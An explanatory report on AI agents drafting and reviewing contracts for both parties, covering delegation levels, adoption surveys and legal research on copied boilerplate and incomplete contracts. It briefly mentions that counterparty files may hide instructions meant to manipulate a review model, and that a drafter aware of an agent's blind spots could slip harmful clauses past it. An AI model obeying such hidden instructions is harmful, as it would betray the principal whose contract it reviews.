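# When AI agents draft and review contracts on both sides of a deal

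## How do AI agents handle a contract on both sides today?

Businesses usually make contracts by exchanging drafts. One party writes a draft, the other party (its counterparty) returns it with changes, and they continue until both are willing to sign. Lawyers and contract managers used to do all of this by hand, but companies now give parts of the work to large language models. These AI systems, trained on very large collections of text, can read, explain and rewrite contracts. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over several steps on someone's behalf, with access to files and tools. The person or company it acts for is its principal.

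A drafting agent writes contract text for the party it works for, and a reviewing agent reads and marks up text that the counterparty sent. If only one party uses AI, a person on the other side still reads the draft. If both do, and their agents run on the same or closely related models, the reviewing agent may miss the drafting agent's mistakes. How serious this is depends on what the agents do in a deal and how much of it people still see.

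### One deal, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeping firm with twelve employees rents cloud servers to store its clients' records, at $5,000 a month for two years. The hosting company's contract is forty pages long. Clause 12 caps the host's liability at twelve months' fees, or $60,000. Schedule 4, a data protection annex near the end, lifts that cap for losses from a breach of the customer's data. If the host is at fault for a breach that costs the firm $300,000, the firm can claim the full amount under this exception, rather than only $60,000. Clause 12 does not mention Schedule 4, so anyone who reads the clause alone will think the cap applies to data breaches too.

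Each principal starts by giving its agent instructions. Larger companies keep a playbook, a written list of preferred, acceptable and forbidden terms, which the agent follows. ACC Docket's *AI-Augmented Contract Negotiation*, a guide for in-house lawyers, recommends also giving the system fallback clauses, a record of past compromises and a map of who must approve what. The host's playbook might prefer a cap of twelve months' fees, accept twenty-four, and allow an exception only for data breaches. The bookkeeping firm may have no playbook. Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse Contract AI Use Accelerating* (2026), which summarises a survey by the contract-software company LegalOn, reports that most legal departments had some playbook or clause library, but only a small minority had fully comprehensive playbooks. A thin playbook leaves more of the judgement to the model, and both sides may be using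 the same model.

The host's drafting agent then fills in the company's template with the price, the dates and the service levels. Most of the forty pages are standard clauses, or boilerplate, that pass from one contract to the next with little or no negotiation. A person at the host may check only the parts the agent filled in.

The draft goes to the buyer, whose reviewing agent produces a redline, a copy that shows every proposed deletion and insertion as a tracked change. Anthropic's guide to Claude for Word, an add-in that puts its Claude models inside Microsoft Word, suggests asking what the liability cap is and whether it is mutual, or asking for a summary of the main terms and "anything off-market". An off-market term departs from what contracts of that type usually say. It may still match the default rule, the term the law supplies when a contract is silent, and many terms that depart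 from the default rule, such as an ordinary liability cap, are normal in the market. Microsoft's *Legal Agent*, the documentation for a rival tool in Word, describes a review against the playbook, with suggested edits and links to the language behind each suggestion. Microsoft also warns that in long or complex documents the agent may miss relevant clauses or misapply the playbook, and that by default it does not consider which country's law applies. A miss in Schedule 4, for example, would be expensive. The firm's owner can check each finding the agent lists, but will discover what it left out only by reading the contract.

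Now the host's agent reads the buyer's redline, sorts the changes by importance and drafts a reply. Suppose it also narrows the exception in Schedule 4 to breaches caused by "gross negligence", a much more serious failing than ordinary carelessness. The wording of Clause 12 stays the same, but its cap now covers most data breaches. The tracked change is visible, but to explain it properly, the buyer's agent has to connect three new words in Schedule 4 with the cap some thirty pages earlier.

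A person is most likely to look at the contract during approval. ACC Docket advises that a lawyer approve every redline an AI system produces, and suggests manual review whenever the system's match to the playbook falls below 90 percent. It also proposes a list of clauses that always go to a lawyer, such as caps on indemnification (a promise to cover the other party's losses), intellectual property warranties and changes of governing law. Under such a list, an edit to clause 12 would probably reach a lawyer. An edit to Schedule 4 might reach one only if someone had listed it or the agent recognised it as a change to the cap. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) describes similar safeguards for companies' purchasing agents: approval rules, databases for checking costs, escalation procedures and a final human sign-off.

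Both parties then sign, usually through an electronic signature service. Contract law determines whether a signature applied by an agent binds the company. Models are also used after signing, while the contract is being performed. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes a utilities company whose software, made by the British firm Luminance, spots chances to renew contracts early at a discount. The software drafts the new contract and may prepare the covering email, but a person has to send it. In the hosting deal, an agent that drafts a renewal from the old text would carry the narrowed exception into the next two years.

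### From suggested edits to closed deals

How much a person sees depends on how far the principal has delegated. Revilla and Saenz distinguish three stages. In the assisted stage, a model suggests edits and people decide what to send out. Claude for Word and Legal Agent belong to this stage when used as their makers intend. Anthropic does not recommend sending its add-in's output to a counterparty without human review, and Microsoft calls all of its agent's output advisory.

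In the semi-autonomous stage, the agent negotiates within limits. It can accept clauses its principal approved beforehand or move a price within a set range, but people make the important decisions. The host's agent might agree on its own to a cap of up to twenty-four months' fees and ask a manager about anything higher. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement, according to Revilla and Saenz.

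A fully autonomous agent closes the deal. Walmart, for example, lets software settle replenishment terms for cheap, frequently purchased items without human approval.

It is not always clear which systems are fully autonomous. Revilla and Saenz also classify the chipmaker AMD's use of a Luminance tool to mark up non-disclosure agreements as fully autonomous, although marking up an agreement falls short of concluding it. Accounts of Pactum, the company behind Walmart's negotiating software, conflict. Artificial Lawyer's *Anthropic’s Project Deal* describes Pactum's agent as assisting in a negotiation that people lead. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* tells prospective customers that their own team sets "the strategy, the limits and the approvals" and that its agents run routine negotiations inside those limits. These descriptions may be compatible, since a manager who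 fixes the limits in advance has in a sense approved every deal that falls within them. But that manager has not read any particular contract, so approval in advance is about as useful as no review for catching a defect in the text.

### Why an opponent's reading works as a check

A contract normally gets a second reading from someone with a reason to find fault. The host's lawyer has little incentive to search the draft for terms that hurt the buyer, but the buyer's lawyer is paid to look for them. Some defects hurt both parties, such as a reference to a clause that no longer exists, and either lawyer may catch them. The two lawyers have also learned from different deals and disputes, so they tend to notice different problems.

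The value of a second reading depends on whether the two readers miss the same defects. If each misses one defect in five, and their misses are unrelated, only one defect in twenty-five gets past both. If they miss the same defects, one in five gets past both, and the second reading adds nothing. Two agents can receive opposed instructions, as two lawyers can, so delegating the work to agents largely preserves the conflict of interest, but it may not preserve the difference in experience that leads two lawyers to miss different defects.

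The old arrangement also let errors through, because an opponent who noticed one in its own favour could keep quiet about it. Many contracts never had a careful second reader. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that about 20% of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. A twelve-person bookkeeping firm might well have signed the host's form after a glance at the price. For that firm, an imperfect AI reviewer is probably a gain, even if it shares some of the drafter's weaknesses. Protection is lost when the AI reviewer replaces an independent lawyer, or when the host relaxes its own checks because it assumes the buyer's side will complain if something is wrong.

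### What "similar" can mean

Two agents are most alike when they are copies of one model. They then have identical parameters, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds to a text, and differ only in their instructions and documents. Models from the same family are the next most alike. A developer often sells a large version and cheaper small ones, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, which Liang and Xu set against each other in their experiments. These models are likely to share much of their training, though the smaller one may make mistakes that the larger one avoids. Models from different developers share no parameters, but they may have learned from largely the same text, including publicly available contracts and legal commentary.

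A product's name doesn't reliably show which model it runs. Anthropic offers several models inside Claude for Word, and a customer's administrator can restrict the choice, so two companies with the same add-in may be running different models. A buyer and a host could also choose competing brands and end up with the same model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* quotes Mark Pike, associate general counsel at Anthropic, on more than 20 links between Claude and outside legal software, and on an ecosystem that partners like to see "built on top of Claude". A link does not prove that a given product relies on Claude to read contracts.

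Agents that run on different models can also be alike if they use the same product, because the vendor may supply the same clause library or the same benchmarks of what is normal in the market. ACC Docket suggests supplementing a company's own past contracts with broader industry data, to keep the system from repeating old biases. That is sensible for one company, but if all of a vendor's customers do it, their agents will measure drafts against more similar standards.

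The parties may not know that they both use the same model. According to ACC Docket, no rule requires a company to tell its counterparty that it uses AI in a negotiation, and Revilla and Saenz list disclosure among the safeguards companies should adopt. As long as disclosure is voluntary, neither side can be sure whether the other is using AI to review its draft, or which model, and outsiders cannot count the deals in which both sides use the same one.

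### How far practice has gone

Surveys leave little doubt that in-house lawyers now use AI routinely, though the survey questions differ and most of the surveys come from companies that sell legal software. The highest figure is from Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), which found that 86% of 300 American in-house professionals use generative AI for legal work, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024. It also found that 37% use it extensively. *‘We now ask the AI first’* (Wheway, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 250 senior in-house lawyers in Britain and Europe, run with Thomson Reuters. In that survey, 82% were already implementing generative AI in their teams, and close to 60% considered it reliable "completely" or "a lot", up from 40% a year earlier. *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), from the legal news service Law360, measures frequency of use and found that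 56% of in-house lawyers use AI at least three times a week.

LegalOn's December 2025 survey of 452 in-house professionals found that 52% were using or evaluating AI for contract review. LegalOn's *AI Adoption in Contract Review Doubles Year-Over-Year* also reports that active use had doubled within a year and that only 5% had no interest. In the same survey, 78% were comfortable with an agent doing the first pass of a review under a lawyer's supervision, a form of assisted delegation.

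Each of these figures describes only one side of a deal. If legal departments were paired at random, Everlaw's 86% would imply that both sides use AI in about 74% of their deals, and LegalOn's 52% would imply about 27%. Both results are extrapolations rather than measurements. Everlaw counts people who may use AI for research and never for contracts, LegalOn includes teams that were only trying the tools out, and both leave out small firms with no legal department, like the hosting customer.

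AI tools for contract review have become ordinary office software. Anthropic released Claude for Word as a public beta on 10 April 2026, with legal contract review first among its example uses, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic brings Claude into Microsoft Word* (2026). It has since made the add-in available on all its paid plans. In *Word*, Chauhan (2026) announced Microsoft's Legal Agent on 30 April for customers in an early-access programme. Microsoft (2026) extended the preview from the United States to the rest of the world in June, and in October it still gave no date for general release. These first-hand accounts describe what the products can do but contain no figures on how often both parties to a contract use them. In its guide, Anthropic promotes the add-in for reviewing a counterparty's changes, but also tells customers to open only trusted documents and names counterparty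 files among those that may hide instructions meant to manipulate the model.

The best-known deployment is Walmart's negotiations with suppliers, which use AI on only one side. Van Hoek and colleagues, two of them Walmart managers, describe a chatbot that negotiates with human suppliers. In a three-month pilot at Walmart Canada, it reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain. These suppliers sold things like shopping carts and fleet services. The work is also narrower than contract drafting, since Pactum's models write no new clauses, according to *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table*, an *IEEE Spectrum* extract published by Human Progress. The system gathers information on past purchases and market prices and sends the supplier perhaps three offers. The supplier accepts or declines, and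 the purchase goes ahead once the terms fall within the range the customer set.

Use has grown since the pilot. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and the telecoms company Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale, with binding results. Pactum claims more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending, and 2,500 autonomous negotiations at the manufacturer Honeywell alone. It also claims that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator. These are marketing figures, and they measure cost, speed and satisfaction rather than the quality of the contracts, which can have gaps even when the supplier is happy with the negotiation.

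Cases with AI on both sides are few, and the companies that built the software staged them. In November 2023 Luminance demonstrated its system negotiating a non-disclosure agreement between itself and a client. The same product acted for both parties, and people were involved only to sign. In April 2026 Artificial Lawyer, writing about Anthropic's Project Deal, observed that contract review was still not fully autonomous between two parties, in part because both would need agents. In Project Deal, an experiment, Claude agents traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Colliander (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that Anthropic was still consulting law firms in October about how an agent should press its client's case while treating the other side properly.

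The strongest claim so far came in June 2026, when ClawBank, which sets up companies and bank accounts for AI agents, and Shodai, which turns agreements into software, announced that two incorporated agents had negotiated, signed and carried out a Ricardian contract, a legal text tied to code that a computer can execute. iProfesional's *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026) reports that the agents settled the work, price, deadlines and conditions for acceptance, then signed through an ordinary electronic signature service. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, said that it "was not a scripted demo" and that the agents' only goal was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* attributes the whole story to the two companies. ClawBank had developed the agents on both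 sides, so the negotiation tested very little of what an independent counterparty would bring. The contract was for a logo, with a single milestone, so it also didn't test whether both agents could keep the clauses and schedules of a longer contract, such as a forty-page hosting agreement, consistent with each other.

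## What does research on boilerplate show about errors that both sides copy?

Lawyers on opposite sides of a deal were relying on the same wording long before they used AI. A lawyer who needs a liability cap or an arbitration clause usually copies one from an earlier contract, and the other side's lawyer usually accepts it because the wording is familiar. If the clause is defective, both lawyers have passed the defect on. Legal scholars have studied this copying for decades, mostly in bonds, mergers and other large deals, where the contracts are public and the lawyers on both sides are experienced and well paid. Their findings give some idea of how much the other side's review helps when both sides have the same idea of a normal clause.

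### Why both sides keep the same words

Copying a standard term is often sensible. *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting* (Kahan and Klausner, 1996) distinguishes two advantages of using one. Learning benefits come from the term's past use. The drafter saves time, avoids mistakes in wording and can look up how courts have read the term. Network benefits come from other people's use of the same term while the contract is in force. Courts keep interpreting it, more lawyers know how it works, and investors can price a bond that contains it without studying it again. Kahan and Klausner compare this to video recorders, which became more useful as more people bought them. In the hosting deal, an ordinary cap of twelve months' fees gives the host and the bookkeeping firm wording that both their lawyers recognise.

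Switching costs also give firms a reason to keep using the same form. *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting (or the Economics of Boilerplate)* (Kahan and Klausner, 1997) traces these costs to learning and network effects inside a single firm. For example, a host that has used one form for ten years has staff who know it and hundreds of live contracts that match it.

The same advantages can keep a bad clause in use. Suppose that clearer wording on how clause 12 and Schedule 4 fit together would save the host and the customer $600 each in expected disputes. The change would cost each of them $200 in legal time and $500 in lost familiarity, because future rulings on the standard wording may not apply to theirs. If these two parties act alone, each loses $100 (600 − 200 − 500), so they keep the old clause. If the whole market changed, the new wording would in time become familiar,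 and each would gain $400 (600 − 200). If b is the improvement, c the cost of redrafting and n the lost benefit of common use, then whenever c < b < c + n, parties acting alone keep a clause that they would be better off changing if everyone else changed it too.

A single deal can produce a similar result without any network benefits. Suppose changing a clause is worth $600 to each side, but the party that raises the point has to pay the full $800 for drafting and explaining the change. Neither side will raise it, even though the total benefit of $1,200 exceeds the cost. They could split the bill, but few people would negotiate that for one clause among hundreds.

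Lawyers may also prefer the standard clause for reasons of their own. Clients find it hard to judge drafting when they receive it, so they judge a lawyer by how the contract turns out. Kahan and Klausner argue that a standard term usually has a narrower range of outcomes than a new one. A lawyer with only one career to risk, they argue, may therefore choose the standard term even when a tailored one would be worth more to the client on average. They offer this as a hypothesis and make no claim about how common it is.

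Their 1997 article tested the economic part of the theory on event risk covenants, which companies often included in bonds in the late 1980s to protect lenders against events such as a debt-financed takeover. They found moderate to strong support for learning or network effects and for switching costs. They also found that underwriters, the banks that bring bonds to market, significantly influenced which covenants companies chose. The wording therefore depended partly on intermediaries that worked on many deals at once, as AI models and contract-software vendors now do.

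### A clause that almost nobody understood

In some cases lawyers have copied a clause for so long that they no longer know what it means. Choi et al. (2017) call this a contractual black hole in *The Black Hole Problem in Commercial Boilerplate*. Bernstein (2017), in *Black Hole Apparitions*, a response to their article, describes how one forms: lawyers repeat the clause by rote, more or less random variations in the wording appear, and no court or industry body confirms what any of them means. A drafter who sees two versions then cannot tell whether the difference matters.

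The main example is the *pari passu* clause in sovereign bonds, which governments issue to borrow money. *Pari passu* is Latin for "on an equal footing", and the clause promises that the bonds will rank equally with the government's other debts. This could mean only that the government will not give other lenders a better legal claim, or it could mean that whenever the government pays one group of lenders, it must pay the others in proportion. The difference hardly matters until a government stops paying and then settles with some of its lenders.

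Argentina defaulted in 2001, and in 2005 and 2010 most of its bondholders exchanged their bonds for new ones worth much less. A minority refused and sued in New York for full payment. In December 2011 a federal judge ruled that Argentina had broken the pari passu clause in the old bonds, and later barred it from paying the new bonds unless it also paid the holdouts. The appeals court agreed. Argentina defaulted again in July 2014, and the bondholders who had accepted the exchange went unpaid too. The clause eventually benefited the holdouts, but not Argentina or most of its bondholders.

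Choi et al. think the New York courts arguably misread the clause. Choi et al. found no meaningful revisions until late 2014, about three years after the first ruling, and in the meantime governments issued trillions of dollars of bonds with the uncorrected clause. This delay conflicts with the traditional view of contract law, which holds that a misreading shouldn't matter for long because parties who dislike a court's interpretation can exclude it in their next contract.

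The problem was well known by then, so ignorance cannot explain the whole delay. Sophisticated parties and their lawyers can know that a term is poor and still be unable to change it easily, according to a summary of Kahan's account on Credit Slips, a blog on debt and bankruptcy. A government that rewrites its clause alone must sell an unfamiliar bond, and may seem to concede that its older bonds carry the meaning it dislikes. The revisions followed a model clause that the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published in August 2014. This fits the findings of *Revising Boilerplate* (Choi, Scott and Gulati, 2019), which compared private and public company transactions. It found that widespread change depended on industry-wide events that signalled to lawyers that others were about to revise their clauses too, and that large law firms appeared to speed up the change.

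Pari passu is one clause in one market, and scholars studied it because it had gone badly wrong. It shows that experienced lawyers on both sides can leave a known defect in place for years, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

### What the other side's lawyers changed

*Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts* (Nyarko, 2019) examines half a million contracts that companies reported to the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2000 and 2016. Only 44% had a forum clause, which states where the parties may sue or must arbitrate, although 75% specified which law applied. Without a forum clause, American default rules decide which courts can hear a case, and they often allow several.

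Errors that both sides copy can be expensive. The telecoms company Sprint had promised in its contracts with ten regional partners not to compete with them. The contracts named the governing law but no forum for most disputes. When Sprint announced a merger with its rival Nextel in 2004, partners sued in both Delaware and Illinois. Sprint added forum clauses to the contracts, but the cases remained so complex and costly that it bought eight of the ten partners, one of them for $4.3 billion. The missing clause was only part of Sprint's problem, because the partners also had a serious claim under the promise not to compete.

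To find out whether the other side's lawyers add a missing forum clause, Nyarko had to work out which side had supplied the template. For each contract between two law firms, Nyarko compared the first tenth of the text with contracts that each firm had drafted in the previous year without the other. If one firm had an almost identical earlier contract and the other had nothing close, the firm with the match had probably written the first draft. The new contract had a forum clause 87% of the time when that firm's earlier contract had one, and 15% of the time when it did not. The other firm's earlier practice made no measurable difference. Even firms that normally used a forum clause apparently did not insist on one when the other side's draft left it out.

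The pattern appears in three acquisitions by Huron, a consulting company, for $60 million, $65 million and $30 million. Three different law firms represented the sellers, but Huron's lawyers seem to have used the same template each time. None of the final agreements had a forum clause.

Nyarko tested whether clients choose law firms for their templates by studying firms that collapsed, which forced their clients to find new lawyers for reasons unrelated to drafting. The clients' use of forum clauses changed after the move. Partners who changed their drafting practice after moving to a new firm kept their clients about as often as partners who did not. Nyarko also found no sign that firms revised their templates after the Supreme Court changed the rules on where companies can be sued, in decisions that began in 2011, or after it made forum clauses easier to enforce in 2013.

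A party may leave out a forum clause on purpose to keep its options open, but most companies used the clause in some contracts and not in others, which doesn't look like a deliberate policy. Lawyers may help somewhat, since 74% of the contracts with an identifiable law firm had a forum clause. But companies also tend to hire outside lawyers for more complex deals, and that complexity may partly explain the higher figure.

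Lawyers drafting merger agreements change much of the text they copy, but still leave in details from earlier deals. In *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, Anderson and Manns (2016) compared 12,407 merger agreements from 1994 to 2014 word by word, in about 77 million pairs, to find the earlier agreement from which lawyers had copied each one. The typical source was a little over a year old. Between the source and the final agreement, lawyers inserted or deleted about 22,000 words, in documents of about 27,000 words.

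Anderson and Manns regard much of this editing as cosmetic. Nyarko notes that other scholars strongly contest that conclusion, and counting changed words cannot settle the dispute, because a single word can reverse a clause. The evidence on the choice of source is clearer. Where Anderson and Manns could trace the acquirer's law firm, that firm had represented the acquirer in the source deal in 1,488 of 2,791 cases. The target's law firm had played no part in the source deal in 2,046 of 2,719 cases. The target's lawyers therefore usually began with a buyer's draft whose history they did not know, and although they could negotiate its substance, professional etiquette discouraged them from rewriting it.

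That partly explains why opposing lawyers leave defects in place. Their clients pay them to win particular points in a document someone else wrote. A forum clause that might matter in a lawsuit years later is rarely one of those points, and a lawyer who raises it uses up time and goodwill on a change that may help the other side just as much.

### Arguing from the last deal

Parties do negotiate some terms, but earlier deals shape those negotiations too. *Precedent Terms*, by Buccola and Hoffman, draws on interviews with arrangers, borrowers and investors in the market for leveraged loans (loans to companies that already carry a lot of debt). It describes terms that vary from deal to deal and matter economically but do not affect the price, because nobody can work out what a small change is worth.

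Their main example is a clause that limits how much better a borrower's terms can be for later lenders than for the original ones. Suppose a company has a $100 million loan at 8% and later borrows more at 9%. If the contract allows a gap of 0.25 percentage points, the company must raise the rate on the old loan to 8.75%, which costs it an extra $750,000 a year. If the contract allows 0.75 points, the old rate rises only to 8.25%, which costs an extra $250,000 a year. This is easy to calculate once the second loan exists, but when the parties sign the first contract, they don't know whether there will be a second loan, what its terms will be, or how the limit will interact with the rest of the agreement.

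So they argue from recent deals instead. A party that wants something different has to justify it, and according to Buccola and Hoffman, one that ignores recent practice altogether risks appearing to negotiate in bad faith. Relying on recent deals saves a lot of argument and stops the drafter from taking whatever it wants, but it also makes a weakness hard to remove once enough of those deals contain it. Investors complain that loan contracts now give borrowers too much freedom, and some borrowers' lawyers privately agree, yet the terms survive.

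The evidence comes from interviews in a single market, and professional negotiators may overrate the importance of what they negotiate. But if the account is right, a determined opponent offers less protection against copied errors than it might seem, because the opponent negotiates hard only within the range of terms that recent contracts have made acceptable.

### How clauses get updated

Companies do revise their standard clauses, particularly when they see the consequences. *Learning in Standard-Form Contracts*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Marotta-Wurgler, followed business and consumer contracts over seven years. Sellers were more likely to revise terms they could learn about from experience than terms they could not. For example, a hosting company soon discovers whether its late-payment clause works, because some customers pay late every month, but it may be years before a data breach tests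 Schedule 4.

Contracts have also been slow to address AI. Technology service contracts could specify, for example, who pays if an AI system produces faulty work, or whether a supplier may train a model on the customer's data. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) looked at more than 670 publicly filed technology service and development agreements signed since the beginning of 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. AI-specific terms rarely appeared in them.

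Not all of these agreements needed such a term. General clauses on confidentiality or defective work may cover some of the same risks, and some of the deals may not have involved AI. Publicly filed contracts also come mostly from larger companies. But one would expect technology lawyers to deal with these risks first, and they had more than three years to do it. The result looks a lot like Nyarko's, in that most templates did not change after a new problem arose.

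### Will models copy more, or revise more?

AI agents could make the copying worse. In a post that DealLawyers.com discusses in *M&A Agreements* (2025), Melissa Sawyer of the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell partly blames technology for merger agreements getting longer. She says lawyers collect the other side's earlier agreements and use software, now with AI, to quickly assemble "Frankenstein drafts" from them. Sawyer thinks this leads to "feature creep" and "recency bias". These are a practitioner's impressions rather than measurements, but Anderson and Manns found a strong preference for recent sources even before language models were in use.

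Models may also lean towards usual terms. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) removed negotiated terms from real contracts and asked people and language models to predict them from the remaining text. The models were right 88% of the time, against 59% for experienced lawyers. They were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. A drafting agent with the same tendency would often write the ordinary clause where its principal needed a different one, and a reviewing agent might not flag it.

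The experiment doesn't show quite that much, however, because predicting a hidden term is a different task from drafting one for a client with a playbook. The predictions also depended on the particular deal: when Arbel and Hoffman changed other terms in a contract, the predictions moved in the direction the new wording implied. They estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the specific text.

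Merger lawyers copy from many different earlier agreements, so a mistake in one family of documents tends to stay in that family. Anderson and Manns found that after ten rounds of copying, an agreement was not much more similar to its original than to a random agreement. The American Bar Association's model merger agreement, which took more than fifteen years to write, did almost nothing to make agreements more uniform, and only one agreement in the data resembled it by more than half. AI models might weaken this protection. If many companies' agents use one AI model's version of a normal clause, the same mistake could turn up in unrelated contracts (a later section deals with uniformity across a market).

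On the other hand, models make revision much cheaper. In the earlier example, if an agent cuts the cost of redrafting from $200 to $20, the host and the customer each gain $80 from changing the clause on their own (600 − 20 − 500), where before each lost $100. A party also has a reason to raise the point if doing so costs it $80 rather than $800. Models could also reduce the benefit of common wording, because an agent can read an unfamiliar clause in seconds. But they cannot supply the missing court rulings. If those rulings account for most of the $500 benefit of common wording, or if the true figure is $700, cheaper drafting alone will not lead the parties to change the clause.

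An agent has no career to protect and no professional etiquette to follow, unless its training or instructions give it similar concerns. The lawyer who supervises it still has both, and may reject an unusual edit because of them. Anderson and Manns suggest showing drafters how the text has changed over its last few generations, so that they can remove leftovers from earlier deals. A reviewing agent with access to those documents could routinely show this history to the supervising lawyer to help them decide on an edit. An agent that writes a clause from what it learned in training usually cannot trace the wording to a particular contract, so there may be no history to check.

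Central suppliers might make correction even easier. Drahozal (2024) argues in *Third-Party Boilerplate Providers and Contractual Black Holes* that boilerplate from third parties, such as arbitration institutions, seems less likely to lose its meaning than boilerplate from law firms, and that these providers seem more likely to revise it after a court misinterprets it. A software vendor that maintains a clause library is in a similar position because it can correct a clause once for all its customers. By contrast, the developer of a general-purpose model has not deliberately written a standard clause and may not know which version its model tends to produce.

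None of these studies tested AI agents on both sides of a contract, so we don't know whether agents defer to the first draft as strongly as Nyarko's law firms did. A playbook would probably help. If it lists a forum clause, a reviewing agent can check the counterparty's draft for one, which seems easier than noticing unprompted that it is missing. Without a playbook, the bookkeeping firm's agent can compare the draft only with the model's default version of a hosting contract, and the host's agent may have left the clause out because of that same default.

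## Why do contracts have gaps, and do AI drafters fill them?

A lawyer can fill a gap like a missing forum clause by copying one sentence. Other gaps concern events that the standard form does not cover. For example, the hosting contract might not specify what happens if the host shuts the data centre that holds the bookkeeping firm's records. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what happens in every situation that could matter, and nearly all real contracts are incomplete.

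AI makes it much cheaper to write a contingency clause, which sets out what happens if a stated event occurs. Whether agents will therefore fill most gaps depends on why people left them.

### The cost of writing a clause

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the host will shut the data centre at short notice during the two years. The move would cost the firm $200,000, and a clause that guarantees notice and help with the transfer would avoid the whole loss at little cost to the host. The clause is worth $4,000 in expectation (0.02 × $200,000). The parties do better without it if their lawyers would charge $6,000 to draft and agree it, but they should include it if two AI agents can do the same work for $50.

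In general, a clause is worth writing if pL > c, where p is the probability of the event, L is the loss that the clause avoids and c is the cost of agreeing on it. If agreement costs $6,000, a clause that avoids a $200,000 loss is worth writing only if the event's probability is above 3%. If agreement costs $50, the threshold falls to one in 4,000. If cost were the only obstacle, contracts drafted by agents would cover many more events than lawyers' contracts, including quite unlikely ones.

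Dye (1985), in *Costly Contract Contingencies*, modeled costs of this kind. According to Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, the parties in Dye's model pay a fixed cost for every contingency they include. Critics replied that a well-formulated contingency can cost little to add, and that the cost need not rise with the number of contingencies. Tirole separates the "ink costs" of writing terms down from the "search costs" of thinking through what a contract implies. Language models have made ink costs very low, but it is less clear how much they have reduced search costs.

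### Gaps that cheap drafting can leave open

Clauses also have to be read, and Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, points out that fine print can be cheap to write but expensive to understand. In Rasmusen's model, one party offers an extra clause that either helps both sides or secretly helps only the party offering it. The other party can accept it unread, reject it unread, or pay to find out which kind it is.

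Suppose the host proposes a clause that looks useful to the bookkeeping firm. There is an 80% chance that the clause is worth $4,000 to the firm and a 20% chance that its wording will cost the firm $20,000. If the firm accepts the clause unread, it loses an average of $800 (0.8 × 4,000 − 0.2 × 20,000). If it pays a lawyer $3,500 to read the clause and rejects it when it is harmful, it loses an average of $300 (0.8 × 4,000 − 3,500). The firm does best to refuse the clause unread, even though the clause would probably have helped. A host that expects a refusal has no reason to propose the clause.

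A reviewing agent that can read the clause accurately for $50 solves this problem, and the firm gains $3,150 on average. But an agent that missed four out of five harmful clauses would leave the firm $50 worse off than if it always refused the clause. Cheap reading therefore closes this kind of gap only if the agent is reasonably good at spotting harmful wording. A host that knew the agent's weaknesses could also offer harmful clauses more often.

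Parties leave out other terms because they could not prove a breach in court. The firm would like the host's engineers to think hard about its problems, and both sides may be able to tell whether they do, but a judge probably can't. Economists call such a fact unverifiable. Rasmusen adds that parties may then leave out things they could prove, to avoid distorting incentives. If the contract pays a bonus for fast replies but nothing for good ones, the engineers will put speed ahead of quality. Rasmusen classes Oliver Hart and John Moore's work on renegotiation as a study of the effects of incomplete contracts, not their causes. Economists disagree about how much unverifiability explains, because parties who both know a fact can sometimes design a contract that uses it even though a court can't observe it. An AI drafter can quickly write the promise about the engineers, but that doesn't give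 the firm evidence of a breach. Agents might help by keeping records that make some facts easier to prove.

A party that knows about a risk may also keep quiet about it for fear that the other side will conclude it is likely, as in a 1992 model by Kathryn Spier that Tirole summarises. Rasmusen gives the example of an athlete who asks an employer for extra health insurance. The employer may suspect an injury and offer a lower salary. Similarly, a host that proposes a clause about closing its data centre may make the customer wonder whether it plans to do so.

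The law can discourage silence. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner use the term "penalty default" for a default rule that disadvantages the better-informed party, which must then speak up if it wants a different rule. For example, if a host that said nothing about closures had to pay the full cost of one, it would have good reason to raise the subject.

An agent that faithfully serves the host has the same reason to keep quiet as the host does, even if the clause takes little effort to write. Easier drafting could still weaken the signal. If agents routinely put a closure clause in every hosting contract, the other side would learn almost nothing about a particular host from seeing one in a draft.

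### Events that nobody thought of

Tirole's own explanation is that thinking ahead takes effort, so people can fail to foresee even foreseeable events. Everyone knows that the oil price can rise, but two companies may still sign a supply contract without thinking to link their price to it. In Tirole's model, the parties start from a standard design, perhaps an industry form. They know that it may be wrong for them, but they don't know how. The buyer can put effort into finding out before signing. If the design turns out to be wrong after they sign, they renegotiate, and the seller can charge the buyer for agreeing to the change.

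Suppose there is a 20% chance that the host's standard contract is wrong for the bookkeeping firm, which would then lose $10,000 under it. Changing the contract after signing costs $2,000, for a net gain of $8,000. With equal bargaining power, the host takes $4,000 of that. If the firm found the problem before signing, it would avoid both the $2,000 cost and the $4,000 payment, but lose a discount of about $560. The host offers this discount on the standard form because both sides expect that they may have to renegotiate. (The figure assumes that the firm would find such a problem half the time.) The firm therefore gains about $5,400 from a discovery that saves the two parties only $2,000 between them.

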